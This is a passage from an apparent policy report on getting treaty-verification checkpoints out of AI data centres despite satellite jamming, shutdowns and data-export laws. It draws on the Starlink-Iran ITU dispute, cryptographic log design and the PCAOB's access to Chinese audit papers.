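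A jammer can also target the satellite's own receiver, which may disrupt service for users far away. In 2026 Russia complained to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequency use, about interference with its Yamal 402 satellite. According to the ITU's *Summary of Decisions of 102nd Meeting of the RRB* (2026), Russia said the interference had affected television, radio and commercial networks since January 2025, and cited satellite monitoring as evidence that someone in Ukraine was causing it deliberately.

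Interference with satellite positioning can disrupt a terminal indirectly. A terminal uses GPS or a similar system to determine its location and the time, which help it find the next satellite. Jamming can leave it without a position, and false signals (spoofing) can give it a wrong one. The terminal may then connect slowly or lose its connection. The operator may also refuse service if the false position is in an area where the terminal is not authorized.

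Such interference could also come from outside the host country. Lithuania told the ITU in 2026 that it regularly detected jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation near its border with Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave. A data centre near a border could have the same trouble. But a treaty terminal never moves, so its manufacturer could make it less dependent on GPS by storing its coordinates in it.

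### What happened to Starlink in January

*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) cites reports of heavy jamming from 11 January. In some areas, terminals at times lost up to 80 percent of their packets. Elsewhere the interference was weaker or had no effect, as one would expect, since each jammer covers a limited area.

The paper describes the jamming as Iran's response to free Starlink access for Iranians, but reports of heavy jamming began two days before Bloomberg reported the free access on 13 January. SpaceX may have waived the fees before the news came out, or Iran may have started jamming for another reason. Either way, about three days passed between the shutdown and the first reports of heavy jamming, during which a data centre with a working terminal could have exported about 70 hourly checkpoints. A host that planned ahead would start jamming at the same time as it cut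 the cables.

On 5 October, Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, who heads the state body that oversees the internet, told national television that Iran had managed to disable Starlink terminals for the first time in January, but he did not say how. According to an AFP report in Noovo Info's *Accès internet* (2026), no Iranian official had spoken of such a capability before. The reports of packet loss support the weaker claim that Iran made the service much worse in some places some of the time.

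His claim also fits poorly with a warning that Mohammad Hafez Hakami, a deputy communications minister, had given on 30 September. Hakami said that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Digital Impact Lab took the warning mainly as an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals. A power cut would also stop banks, hospitals and water pumps, while terminals with batteries or generators might stay online.

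Radio Farda (2026) reported that by 13 October the head of Iran's National Centre for Cyberspace claimed that systems to counter Starlink were ready. If they became ready only then, Iran's methods in January were probably incomplete, and the patchy results from that month may not be a reliable guide to results in the next shutdown.

### A terminal whose address the host knows

The Iranian government's main difficulty was finding the terminals. It repeatedly told the ITU that they were small and portable and that the country was too large and rugged to search. The host of a treaty data centre would know where the terminal was, and could put one jammer next to the fence, cover the antenna with a metal sheet or switch off a single circuit. Starlink's partial survival in Iran is therefore weak evidence of whether a fixed terminal could withstand a determined host.

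Cutting the power is the easiest of these to guard against. A cheating host would cut power only to the terminal, because cutting it to the whole site would also stop the AI chips. A battery could keep the terminal running for a long time if the terminal sends little data. UNAVCO's *Satellite Communications Summary* describes modems for the Iridium satellite phone network that average about one watt while sending about a megabyte a day. Running at one watt for thirty days takes 720 watt-hours, roughly what a car battery holds.

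A terminal is still useful even though the host can stop it, because the host has to block it separately from cutting the cables, and can hardly pass off jamming as accidental damage from digging. War makes the cause of an outage harder to determine. Iran complained to the ITU in 2026 that the United States and Israel had damaged its telecommunications infrastructure, so even a verifier that knows of a shutdown order can't assume that the lines would otherwise have worked.

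### Article 18 and Resolution 22

The law is on the host's side. Article 18 of the Radio Regulations, the ITU's treaty on radio use, forbids private persons and companies to operate a transmitter without a licence from the responsible government. A satellite terminal is a transmitter. Resolution 22, which an ITU conference adopted in 2019 and revised in 2023, applies the principle to satellite services:

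- Terminals may transmit from a country only if that country has authorized them.
- The state that registered the satellite system with the ITU must, as far as practicable, limit terminals in a country to those the country has authorized.
- If unauthorized terminals appear, the country must do what it can to stop them, and the registering state must cooperate as far as possible.

Norway registered the satellite system that Starlink operates under, with the United States listed as an associated state. In 2023 Iran complained to the Radio Regulations Board, a panel of 12 specialists that decides such disputes in the periods between ITU conferences. ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic* sets out the arguments and the Board's decisions.

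Iran argued that it had never licensed Starlink. People had smuggled in terminals and registered them at addresses abroad. Iran tested one terminal to show that the terminal could connect from inside the country. It said it could not find all the others, so it wanted the operator to disable every terminal on Iranian territory. It later asked the Board to suspend Starlink's frequency assignments, the registered rights to use particular frequencies.

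Norway and the United States answered that Starlink's contracts already prohibited use in countries that had not authorized it. SpaceX had also disabled the terminals that Iran identified. The United States said an operator could not practicably verify the location of every terminal, and Norway reported that SpaceX had said the same. In 2025 both governments said that Iran had supplied no evidence that unauthorized terminals were operating. Norway also refused to make SpaceX comply without an explicit rule requiring it.

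The Board found the practical argument unconvincing. Users in Iran received a warning in English and Persian, so the system could evidently detect their location. SpaceX had also recently disabled over 2,500 illegally operating terminals in one area on its own initiative. The Board criticized Iran for never describing its own efforts to find terminals, but decided that the operator's duty did not depend on Iran finding them first.

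Norway's legal argument was stronger. The Board admitted that Resolution 22 did not explicitly require the operator to locate and disable terminals. It relied on an "implied requirement", which it inferred from the conference's purpose in adopting the resolution. The United States disagreed, and by 2026 it was arguing that the Board had exceeded its mandate.

| Meeting of the Board | Main decision |
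|---|---|
| 92nd, March 2023 | Reminded Norway of the rules and asked Iran for details |
| 94th, 2023 | Asked Norway and the United States to have the terminals disabled immediately |
| 97th, 2024 | Ruled that restrictions in customers' contracts were not enough |
| 98th, 2025 | Found evidence of unauthorized transmissions, and ruled that an operator able to locate such terminals must disable them |
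| 100th, 2025 | Concluded from the 2,500 terminals that SpaceX could locate and disable terminals remotely |
| 101st, 2026 | Found that Norway had broken the rules, but that the Board could not suspend the frequency assignments |
| 102nd, June and July 2026 | Repeated these conclusions after Iran again asked for a suspension |

Neither Norway nor the United States replied to Iran's submission for the 102nd meeting. The Board scheduled its next meeting for 26 to 30 October and decided to report the problem to the ITU's world conference in 2027, which can change the rules.

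On 4 October, three weeks before the October meeting, Iran's foreign ministry summoned the Norwegian ambassador, Paal Bjornestad. According to Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026), the ministry said in a statement that Norway had failed to meet its obligations as a registering state. Iran's state-run Press TV reported the summons the same day in *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion* (2026).

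From 28 February, the day the war began, the ITU's secretariat also treated Iran as having objected to every new frequency filing that might affect it. This kept Iran from losing rights when its messages did not arrive. By July Iran was sending its own comments again, and the Board told the secretariat to ask whether Iran still needed this protection. An AI treaty also needs a rule for when the host country does not respond, but that rule must prevent the host from gaining by its silence.

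### The host and the operator

A host may be able to stop a licensed terminal without a jammer by withdrawing its licence, which makes the terminal unauthorized. Under Resolution 22, the registering state then has to help shut it down, and on the Board's reading the operator must disable it. As with embassy transmitters, the parties could prevent this by authorizing the terminal in the AI treaty.

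Authorization would also strengthen the case against jamming. When Russia complained about its satellite, the Board reminded Ukraine of Article 45 of the ITU's constitution, which forbids harmful interference with other states' radio services. A host that jams a terminal it never licensed can argue that the terminal was illegal, but it would lose that argument if it had authorized the terminal by treaty.

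The operator can also stop the checkpoints, and more quietly, because it can locate a terminal and disable it remotely. Whether it does so depends partly on its own choices and partly on its government. De Selding (2026), in the trade publication Space Intel Report, contrasted Uganda, where it took 24 hours to switch off illegal Starlink terminals, with Iran, where more than two years of effort under the same ITU rules had achieved nothing.

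If an American company provided the link from a Chinese data centre under a treaty between the United States and China, the company could switch off the terminal, on its own initiative or on orders from Washington, and the United States could then accuse China of blocking the log. A Chinese operator could also cut the link at its government's request. Two terminals whose operators answer to different governments would be safer.

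A radio receiver at the site could help settle such disputes, because jamming raises the noise level on the terminal's frequencies and disabling an account does not. If a sealed receiver recorded the noise level every minute and the data centre added the readings to its log, inspectors could later tell whether the terminal had been jammed or its account disabled. The receiver would also need protection, because a metal cover over both antennas would block the terminal's signal while keeping the recorded noise low.

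Because the Board cannot suspend the operator's frequencies, the operator could keep the terminal running if the host withdrew a licence in breach of the AI treaty. The host could still jam or seize the terminal, so keeping it running would help the verifier little at a site the host can reach.

### How little a checkpoint needs

UNAVCO, which supports scientists who use satellite positioning to study the Earth, gives Iridium's maximum data rate as 2,400 bits per second. That is far too slow for video but enough for a checkpoint:

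```
208 bytes × 8 = 1,664 bits
1,664 bits / 2,400 bits per second = 0.69 seconds
```

Quantum-resistant signatures take longer to send but would still fit easily. The times below exclude connection setup, which takes seconds, and the extra data that any network adds.

| Message | Size | Time at 2,400 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint as text, Ed25519 | 208 bytes | 0.7 seconds |
| Stripped checkpoint with the longest consistency proof, Ed25519 | 936 bytes | 3.1 seconds |
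| Checkpoint as text, ML-DSA-44 | about 3,360 bytes | 11 seconds |
| All 2,064 checkpoints from an 86-day cut, Ed25519 | 429 kilobytes | 24 minutes |
| The same with ML-DSA-44 | 6.9 megabytes | 6.4 hours |

The last two rows apply only if the verifier needs every missed checkpoint, for example because a sealed device signed one each hour. Otherwise, the newest checkpoint and a consistency proof are enough.

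A short message also has a better chance of getting through interference. Suppose a terminal loses 80 percent of its packets, the worst figure reported from Iran in January. Video calls fail, and web pages load slowly or not at all, because a page may need hundreds of packets and the usual internet protocols slow down when they detect losses. A 208-byte checkpoint fits into one packet, and the data centre can keep sending copies. If each copy is lost independently, the chance that at least one arrives is

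```
1 − 0.8^n

n = 1      20 percent
n = 10     89 percent
n = 20     99 percent
n = 60     99.9998 percent
```

Sending one copy a minute for an hour would therefore almost certainly be enough. Real interference comes in bursts, so it is better to spread the copies over the hour than to send them all at once. An ML-DSA-44 checkpoint needs about three packets. If the data centre sends each packet 20 times, the chance that all three arrive is about 97 percent. But repetition does not help if the host jams the terminal so strongly that nothing gets through.

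A slow link can also be harder to jam in the first place. A receiver can make out a bit if it collects enough energy from the signal compared with the interference. A slower sender spends longer on each bit, so each bit carries more energy. For a signal spread over a whole frequency band, engineers estimate the advantage this way:

```
Signal relative to jamming, per bit = (S / J) × (W / R)

S   signal power at the receiver        J   jamming power at the receiver
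W   width of the band in hertz          R   bits per second
```

In a 10-megahertz band, the ratio of bandwidth to data rate (W/R) is 1 at 10 million bits per second. At 2,400 bits per second it is more than 4,000, so a jammer needs over 4,000 times as much power to have the same effect.

A slow link has this advantage only if it spreads its signal over the whole band, because a jammer can concentrate its power on a narrow channel. A satellite phone's small antenna also receives from almost every direction, including from a jammer on the ground, while a broadband dish receives mainly from the sky. So a slow commercial link isn't automatically more robust than Starlink, and a treaty terminal would do best with a directional antenna and a signal designed to resist jamming.

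Slow satellite links have worked well where distance and cold are the main problems. UNAVCO reports Iridium links at more than 50 sites in Antarctica and Greenland and calls the network the only one with global coverage. These sites show that a terminal can run on very little power far from any other network, but nobody was trying to block them, so they aren't evidence about jamming. The stronger reason to keep a slow link alongside a broadband one is that the two use different satellites and frequencies, so the host would have to jam both.

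### Fear of spying and targeting

Iran has its own reasons to distrust satellite terminals. According to Xinhua, the Iranian official who received the Norwegian ambassador accused the United States and Israel of abusing Starlink to interfere in Iran, and said its operation there compromised national security. Press TV's *Starlink* (2026) cites what it calls an Israeli admission of smuggling terminals into Iran during unrest early that year. Press TV speaks for the Iranian state, but its account shows what a host country may fear when a foreign government wants to install a terminal.

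SatNews' *SpaceX Denies Starlink Use by Iran as Dispute Escalates Over Terminals* (1 December 2026) reports that the dispute also involved military plans. A broadband terminal at a sensitive site could send out stolen files or live pictures, and an attacker might use the pictures to choose targets or check the damage after a strike. The terminal's position would reveal little, because the treaty would already require the host to declare where the data centre is.

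A slow terminal removes much of the risk. At 2,400 bits per second, it could send at most 26 megabytes a day, so a one-terabyte AI model would take over a century to send. A host could also insist on a terminal without a camera or microphone, and place it in the open some distance from the buildings.

The low rate does not stop short secrets such as an encryption key from leaking, so the host would still want to check each checkpoint before it reaches the terminal. That gives the host another place to block the log, but the two sides could connect the checking equipment to the terminal with a few metres of cable that both can see. If a checkpoint enters the host's equipment and doesn't come out, the host can't blame a distant cable or a national shutdown.

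## Data-export laws and the dispute over Chinese audit papers

A host can also block a checkpoint by making it illegal to send. Data-localization laws require certain data to stay in a country or restrict sending it abroad. The number of countries and regions with localization rules or other controls on data exports grew from 35 in 2017 to 62 in 2023, according to Mondaq's *Data security in China*. If a regulator orders a data centre to hold its checkpoints until a review is complete, they stop leaving the country, and the host can say that it is only applying its own law.

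The strength of that excuse depends on what the message contains. The smallest message is the root hash alone, 32 bytes that mean nothing without the log. An ordinary checkpoint adds the number of entries and sometimes the time. The most revealing message is an answer to a challenge, in which the site sends log entries, such as a record that rack 14 ran from 02:00 to 05:00.

### China's export review

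China's Data Security Law took effect on 1 September 2021. Article 3, in DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form". A root is therefore data, and so is a printout of it that an attaché might carry to an embassy.

Most data can leave China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, restricts exports of personal information and "important data". All other data can in principle cross the border freely, according to the CAC's answers to companies' questions in Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy*. Data is important if tampering with it or leaking it could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. The law also has a stricter class, core data, for matters such as national security.

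A root alone should not count as important data, because leaking it would reveal nothing. Under the CAC's March 2024 *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (translated by Hao, 2024), an exporter need not submit data for review as important unless an authority has told it that the data is important or publicly listed the data as such. Until then, a Chinese data centre could probably send bare roots to a foreign research institute without asking the CAC.

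Log entries would probably need export approval. A Chinese standard for industrial companies, summarized in Conventus Law's *An Overview Of The Developments In China’s Data Security*, counts data as important if it bears on AI security or is unclassified source material for classified documents. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, high-technology data with national-security relevance is highly likely to count as important, if the state has not already classified it as secret. A record of which chips ran a large training job fits that description.

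DigiChina's *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures* (2022) sets out the review:

```
Provincial office checks that the application is complete      5 working days
CAC decides whether to accept the application                  7 working days
CAC assesses the export                                       45 working days, extendable
Total                                                         57 working days
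```

That is more than eleven weeks, enough time for an hourly log to produce about 1,900 checkpoints. But one approval can cover repeated transfers of the same kind, and under the 2024 rule it lasts three years, or about 26,000 hourly checkpoints. The delay therefore matters mainly before the first checkpoint and whenever the parties change the message.

By March 2025 the CAC had completed 298 reviews of proposed data exports. Of these, 44 involved important data, and it refused seven of the 44. The 44 applications listed 509 items of important data, of which the CAC approved 325, so it could approve a checkpoint's root and refuse its number of entries. According to Chik's *China approved more than 90 per cent of overseas data transfers*, the approval rate for all data exports in 2024 was above 90 percent.

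An approved export comes with conditions that could weaken the log. The exporter's contract with the foreign recipient must limit how long the recipient keeps the data and restrict passing it on, but witnesses have to keep checkpoints and compare them with each other. A contract that stopped a witness in Geneva from sending its copy to one in Singapore would have the same effect as a partition attack.

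### Foreign investigators and state secrets

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organizations and individuals in China to give any data stored on the mainland, not only important data, to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without the approval of the "competent authorities". It has no exception for small or harmless data, so it could cover even a root hash on its own. It also sets no deadline for approval. In *China's new Data Security Law restricts cross-border transfers of data* (2021), Jones Day expected the government to issue more detailed rules.

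It is debatable whether a treaty verifier is a law-enforcement body. A foreign ministry that collects checkpoints probably is not, but a US agency that also enforces chip export controls might be. The translations leave some doubt about whether the law covers an international inspectorate, because DigiChina's version refers to institutions "of foreign countries", while the official English text, the National People's Congress's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), refers to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body".

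Article 36 prohibits providing the data, whether or not it leaves the country. An inspector who reads log entries on a screen inside the data centre could therefore need the same approval as one who receives them in Vienna.

An organization that breaks Article 36 risks a fine of up to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan, the organization's business can be suspended, and the people responsible can each be fined up to 500,000 yuan. So an engineer at the operator who isn't sure whether the treaty covers a message will probably not send it.

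A separate law forbids taking state secrets out of the country without approval. The Data Security Law refers to that law but sets no timetable for approvals under it. If the government classified the log of a military data centre, every entry would be secret, and officials could argue that a hash of the entries is secret too.

### Russia, the European Union and the United States

Russia's localization law, Federal Law 242-FZ of 2014, covers only personal data. Companies must keep Russians' personal data in databases on Russian territory, though they may send copies abroad after notifying Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator. If the regulator does not consider the destination's privacy protection adequate, the company has to wait for a review, which normally takes ten working days. The law does not cover a log of chips and power readings unless the log names staff or customers, but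 Russia's separate rules on state secrets could still apply.

Article 32 of the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, restricts foreign governments' access even to data that isn't about people. It requires cloud providers to prevent access that would conflict with EU or national law. A provider may obey a foreign order that rests on an international agreement with the EU or a member state. Without an agreement, the order has to meet several conditions, including that it can be challenged in court. If the provider thinks the data may concern national security, it must consult a national authority, and it may refuse the order if it gets no answer within a month.

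The United States also restricts some data exports to China. Executive Order 14117 is meant to keep countries of concern from obtaining Americans' bulk sensitive personal data and data related to the US government. The Justice Department's rule under that order took effect in April 2025 and applies even to data that a company has encrypted or stripped of names, so hashing alone would not exempt data. However, the rule covers commercial dealings in such data and exempts transfers that an international agreement requires. A company that needs a licence applies to the Justice Department, which aims to answer within 45 days.

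| Rule | What it covers | Who decides | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, export review | Important data and large amounts of personal information | The CAC | 57 working days, or longer |
| China, Article 36 | Any data stored on the mainland, if it goes to foreign investigators | "Competent authorities" | No deadline |
| Russia, 242-FZ and related rules | Personal data | Roskomnadzor | Ten working days for some countries, notice only for others |
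| EU, Data Act Article 32 | Non-personal data that a foreign government demands from a cloud provider | The provider, sometimes after asking a national authority | One month for the authority's answer |
| US, Justice Department rule | Bulk sensitive personal data and government-related data | The Justice Department | Aims for 45 days |

Article 36, the Data Act and the American rule all allow for international agreements. A treaty that expressly requires the checkpoints would therefore solve much of the problem without changing these laws.

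### When a hash counts as personal data

European regulators have dealt with hashes in more detail than most. EU privacy law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers information relating to an identifiable person. A treaty log is mostly about machines, but an entry might name the technician who opened a rack or contain a customer's question to an AI model.

A record about an object can also relate to a person. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* gives the example of a car's service record, which someone could use to judge the mechanic's productivity. A manager could use a rack's maintenance record in the same way.

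The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, discusses hashes in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). A blockchain is a shared list of records whose users can detect any later change. It raises the same difficulty as a transparency log, because nobody can delete an entry unnoticed. The board advises keeping personal data off the chain and storing only a hash made with a secret key or a salt (a long random value), though it still regards that hash as personal data.

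The EU Court of Justice took a more flexible view in September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymized form, without telling the people who wrote them that Deloitte would receive them. The court's summary of its ruling, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), explains that pseudonymized data is not always personal data for a recipient, who may be unable to identify the people behind it. But the duty to inform people depends on whether the body collecting the data can identify them, and the Single Resolution Board knew who had written the comments.

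By that reasoning, a hash of a technician's record could be personal data for the data centre but anonymous for a witness abroad. A verifier, however, can challenge entries, so it has a right to demand the entry behind a hash. The draft anonymisation guidelines treat a legal right to obtain the missing information as a means that the holder is reasonably likely to use, so the hash could be personal data for the verifier. It could also become personal data for a witness that is likely to pass it on to the verifier.

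It is less clear whether a single root over 20 million entries still relates to any one technician. The law may also change. The European Commission proposed adding a test to the GDPR that depends on who holds the data. In February, the European Data Protection Board and the EU's own data-protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject that change (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). A compromise text of May 2026 left out the proposed test, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The draft anonymisation guidelines were open for comment until 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026).

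A treaty can avoid most of this uncertainty by keeping information that identifies people out of the log. An entry can record that "an authorized technician" opened rack 14, while the name stays in the operator's staff records. Chinese rules on important data are simpler in this respect because they depend on the harm a leak could do, and a hash that reveals nothing is harmless whoever holds it.

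### Why each entry needs a random value

A hash is harmless only if nobody can guess its input. With the root alone, a witness can't test a guess about one entry, because the root also depends on all the others. But the witness also receives consistency proofs, which can include hashes of single entries. In the four-entry example, the proof that the log had grown from three entries to four contained C and D, the hashes of E3 and E4. In a log of any length, the proof includes single-entry hashes whenever the old number of entries is odd.

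Suppose the witness knows that each entry gives one of 1,000 racks, "on" or "off", and a second within the last hour. That leaves 1,000 × 2 × 3,600 = 7.2 million possible entries. A laptop can hash them all in seconds and see which result equals C. If the site puts a random value r of 32 bytes in front of each entry, the search becomes hopeless:

```
Without a random value     C = H(0 ‖ E3)           7.2 million guesses
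With a random value        C = H(0 ‖ r3 ‖ E3)      7.2 million × 2^256 guesses
```

The site keeps r3 with the entry and reveals both if an inspector challenges that entry. The random value must have a fixed length, because otherwise a dishonest operator could claim that the first part of an inconvenient entry belonged to the random value and present a shorter entry with the same hash.

Random values also make deletion possible. If the operator deletes an old entry and its random value, the hash stays in the tree and the proofs for all other entries still work. According to the EDPB, nobody should then be able to link the hash to the original data, as long as the hash function remains secure and the random value has not leaked. The log can therefore comply with a privacy law that requires deletion, but such a law also gives a cheating host an excuse to destroy evidence. The treaty should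 require the site to keep every entry for a minimum period, perhaps two years.

The board also recommends cryptographic commitments that are "perfectly hiding", meaning that no amount of computing power can reveal the content. A well-known type, the Pedersen commitment, combines a record m and a random number r:

```
C = g^m · h^r
```

Here g and h are fixed public numbers. For any other record there is some other r that gives the same C, so C alone reveals nothing about m. But anyone who could calculate that other r could present a different record for the same commitment. Ordinary computers can't calculate it, but a large quantum computer could. A treaty log has to stop the host from changing its records, so a hash with a long random value is the better choice.

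### What the log's size and timing give away

Random values do nothing to hide the number of entries, which an ordinary checkpoint states openly. Suppose a site writes an entry whenever a computing job starts, and its checkpoints show this growth:

```
13:00    +150 entries
14:00    +150 entries
15:00    +600 entries
16:00    +150 entries
```

A witness abroad can tell that the site was unusually busy between 14:00 and 15:00. After a year of checkpoints, it would know the site's working hours and holidays, and when new equipment arrived. If each chip wrote one entry an hour, the log's hourly growth would equal the number of chips. A host could reasonably regard this information as sensitive, and a Chinese regulator could argue that a long series of such figures is precise enough to count as important data.

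The remedy is to add the same number of entries every hour, say 1,000, using dummy entries to fill quiet hours. The random values make a dummy's hash indistinguishable from a real entry's. At one kilobyte per entry, the log grows by about 8.8 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. The parties should choose a rate that the site will never exceed, since an overflow would delay entries or reveal a very busy hour. They should also use the same rate for all sites, so that the rate does not reveal which site is larger.

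A fixed rate also removes most of the legal difference between a bare root and a full checkpoint. A witness normally needs the number of entries to check a consistency proof, but if the log grows by exactly 1,000 entries an hour, the witness can calculate it. The site can then send only the root, the proof and the signature, always at the same minute. A missing message still reveals that something went wrong, which the verifier needs to know.

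| Message | Under Chinese law | Under the other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Root alone, with random values in the entries | Probably free to leave, unless an authority lists it or the recipient counts as a law-enforcement body | Hardly regulated if the log contains no personal data |
| Root with size and time | The same at a fixed rate, but open to dispute if the size reveals activity | The same |
| Log entries | Probably important data or a state secret, so approval is necessary | Depends on whether the entries contain personal data or protected business data |

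If the host country's officials approved the export of log entries case by case, they could cheat by releasing the true records and withholding the false ones as secret. The verifier would therefore have to treat a withheld entry as a failed check, as it would a blocked hash.

### Fifteen years without the working papers

The United States and China have already had a long dispute over inspecting records that China did not want to release. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Its inspectors read the auditors' working papers, which document what the auditors checked. Firms in mainland China kept their papers there, and Chinese authorities restricted inspectors' access to them, citing state secrets and national sovereignty.

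In May 2013 the PCAOB signed a memorandum with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. It created a way to request documents for investigations of suspected misconduct, but it set no penalty for refusing a request and did not provide for regular inspections. The Americans later complained that even the requests produced too little.

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law on 18 December 2020, according to the Federal Register. It requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from fully inspecting audit firms. If the PCAOB found that it did for three consecutive years, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have to ban trading in the shares of companies that used those firms.

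In December 2021 the PCAOB found that it could not completely inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong because of positions taken by Chinese authorities. It had never been able to fully inspect a mainland firm, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB designates China and Hong Kong unavailable for audit investigations*.

On 26 August 2022 the two sides signed a new agreement. More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong from September to November, inspecting KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. On 15 December the board announced that it had received complete access, and it withdrew its 2021 findings (Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces 'complete access' to audit papers of Chinese firms*).

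The access has since produced results. PCAOB's *All International Updates* lists the first inspection reports on firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, published in May 2023, and fines that November totalling $7.9 million against three China-based firms and four people. In July 2025 the board revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm over its audits of Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). The PCAOB (2026) published a report, dated 29 January, on its inspection of KPMG's Hong Kong firm. Inspection reports appear some time after the visit, so this one is better evidence of access in 2025 than in late 2026.

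### What changed China's position

The PCAOB credited the new law, which threatened hundreds of Chinese companies with the loss of their American listings. The board had asked Congress for help, so it has an interest in that explanation, but the dates support it. CCH's *Statement on PCAOB’s Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022) notes that full compliance took more than 15 years and an act of Congress. The 2013 memorandum, which carried no penalty, had not opened the firms to inspection in seven years, while the agreement came 20 months after the act.

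In April 2022, China's securities regulator also proposed dropping a domestic rule that required Chinese authorities to lead any on-site inspection by foreign regulators. The change took effect in March 2023. Without it, accountants would have faced conflicting orders even with an agreement in place.

China may have limited what it gave up. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Whatever their reasons, American inspectors would no longer have access to their future audits. A host could do the same under an AI treaty by moving its most sensitive work to sites the treaty does not cover.

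Under the American law, the PCAOB only had to find that an authority's position prevented full inspections. No one had to decide whether China's secrecy concerns were genuine. The penalty followed automatically after a fixed number of years, which Congress shortened from three to two in December 2022. The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* describes the procedure, under which the board can issue a new finding if access ends. An AI treaty could copy the automatic penalty but with a period of days, because a forbidden training run could be over in two months.

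The threat also worked because Chinese companies wanted something that only the United States could withdraw. An AI treaty would need a comparable benefit, such as access to chips or to the other side's checkpoints.

### Reading the papers in Hong Kong

The PCAOB chose both firms without consulting the Chinese government, according to the news site TMTPost. Its inspectors saw complete working papers, kept the information they needed, and could interview everyone who had worked on the audits. The verifier of a treaty log should likewise choose which entries to inspect, see them without deletions, keep what it needs as evidence, and be able to question the operators.

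As a compromise on especially sensitive details, inspectors could see everything but could not take copies of everything. Gary Gensler, then head of the SEC, said when the agreement was signed that certain items, such as personal information, would be view-only.

The inspections took place in Hong Kong, which China's data laws treat as outside the mainland, so the Chinese authorities presumably had to approve the use of KPMG Huazhen's papers there. An AI treaty could have inspectors read log entries in a reading room at the data centre or in another agreed place. They would check each entry against a root that had already left the country.

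Only the results would have to go abroad. Each result takes 9 bytes, 8 for the entry's number and 1 for "passed", "failed" or "withheld", so the results of 3,200 challenges take about 29 kilobytes. The host has a strong motive to classify a failed result as secret, so the treaty should give the results the same export permission as the checkpoints.

### A standing export permission

The treaty should approve the messages once, in advance, for as long as it is in force. The right to communicate in the nuclear inspectors' Model Additional Protocol is a starting point, but it leaves too much for later consultation. The clause would have to deal with specific obstacles in domestic law, for which the Chinese rules are a good test:

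| Treaty term | Obstacle it removes |
|---|---|
| The permission lasts as long as the treaty | Chinese approvals expire after three years |
| Witnesses may keep checkpoints and share them with each other | Export contracts must limit storage and onward transfer |
| The host approves the verifier as a recipient, whatever its legal status | Article 36 requires approval for foreign law-enforcement bodies |
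| Messages in the agreed format are neither important data nor state secrets | Authorities can list or classify data |
| Nobody may punish staff for sending them | Employees risk personal fines |

The permission should cover only a fixed format, so that the host does not authorize the export of arbitrary data. An annex could specify the length and order of every field: a 32-byte root, a consistency proof of limited length, a signature and, for inspections, the table of results. Software on the host's side can reject anything else before it leaves. Ordinary export law would still apply to all other data from the site.

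The format will have to change one day, for example when the parties replace a signature scheme. Chinese rules can require a new review when the scope or type of exported data changes. The treaty should let a joint committee approve the change and keep the old format valid until the new one works.

The clause must also take precedence over domestic law, in practice as well as on paper. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not use its internal law to justify breaking a treaty. That rule binds the state but does not protect an engineer whom a local regulator threatens to fine. In the United States, a later act of Congress can override a treaty in the domestic courts. Each party should therefore pass its own exemption before the first site starts sending checkpoints. China's export-review rules allow such an exemption, because other laws and administrative regulations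 take precedence over them.

### If the host reclassifies the data

The government could still withdraw the exemption by declaring that new circumstances have turned the roots into important data. The boundaries of that category are already changing. DLA Piper's *China's free trade zone negative lists* (2026) warns that some companies may hold important data without realizing it, and that lists for the free-trade zones could influence regulators across the country.

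Existing Chinese procedure would allow a long interruption. Once an authority notifies an exporter that its data is important, the exporter has two months to apply for a review, which then takes 57 working days or more. A cautious operator would stop sending data when the notice arrived, which could interrupt the log for about 140 days, more than twice the length of a 60-day training run. The CAC can also end an export that it has already approved. A change in the recipient country's data laws can require a new application, so an unrelated dispute over data could interrupt the log. Article 26 of the Data Security Law also allows China to retaliate against countries that discriminate against it in data matters.

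No treaty can prevent a sovereign state from doing this. But a host that uses a legal order cannot blame a broken cable, because somebody in its government has to issue the order. The order might be secret, in which case the operator could not explain why the checkpoints had stopped. The treaty should therefore require the host to notify the verifier before any legal restriction takes effect.

Other governments may sympathize more with reclassification than with a cable fault as an excuse for stopping checkpoints, because they also protect secrets. The treaty can weaken that excuse by counting a legal stoppage against the same fixed allowance as any other outage. A host that discovers a real leak could ask the joint committee to change the format while the old messages continue. If the host can't accept sending the old messages in the meantime, it could stop them, but it would have to admit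 inspectors to the site within 24 hours and let them stay until the checkpoints resume.

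## How the channels compare, with a worked design for one data centre

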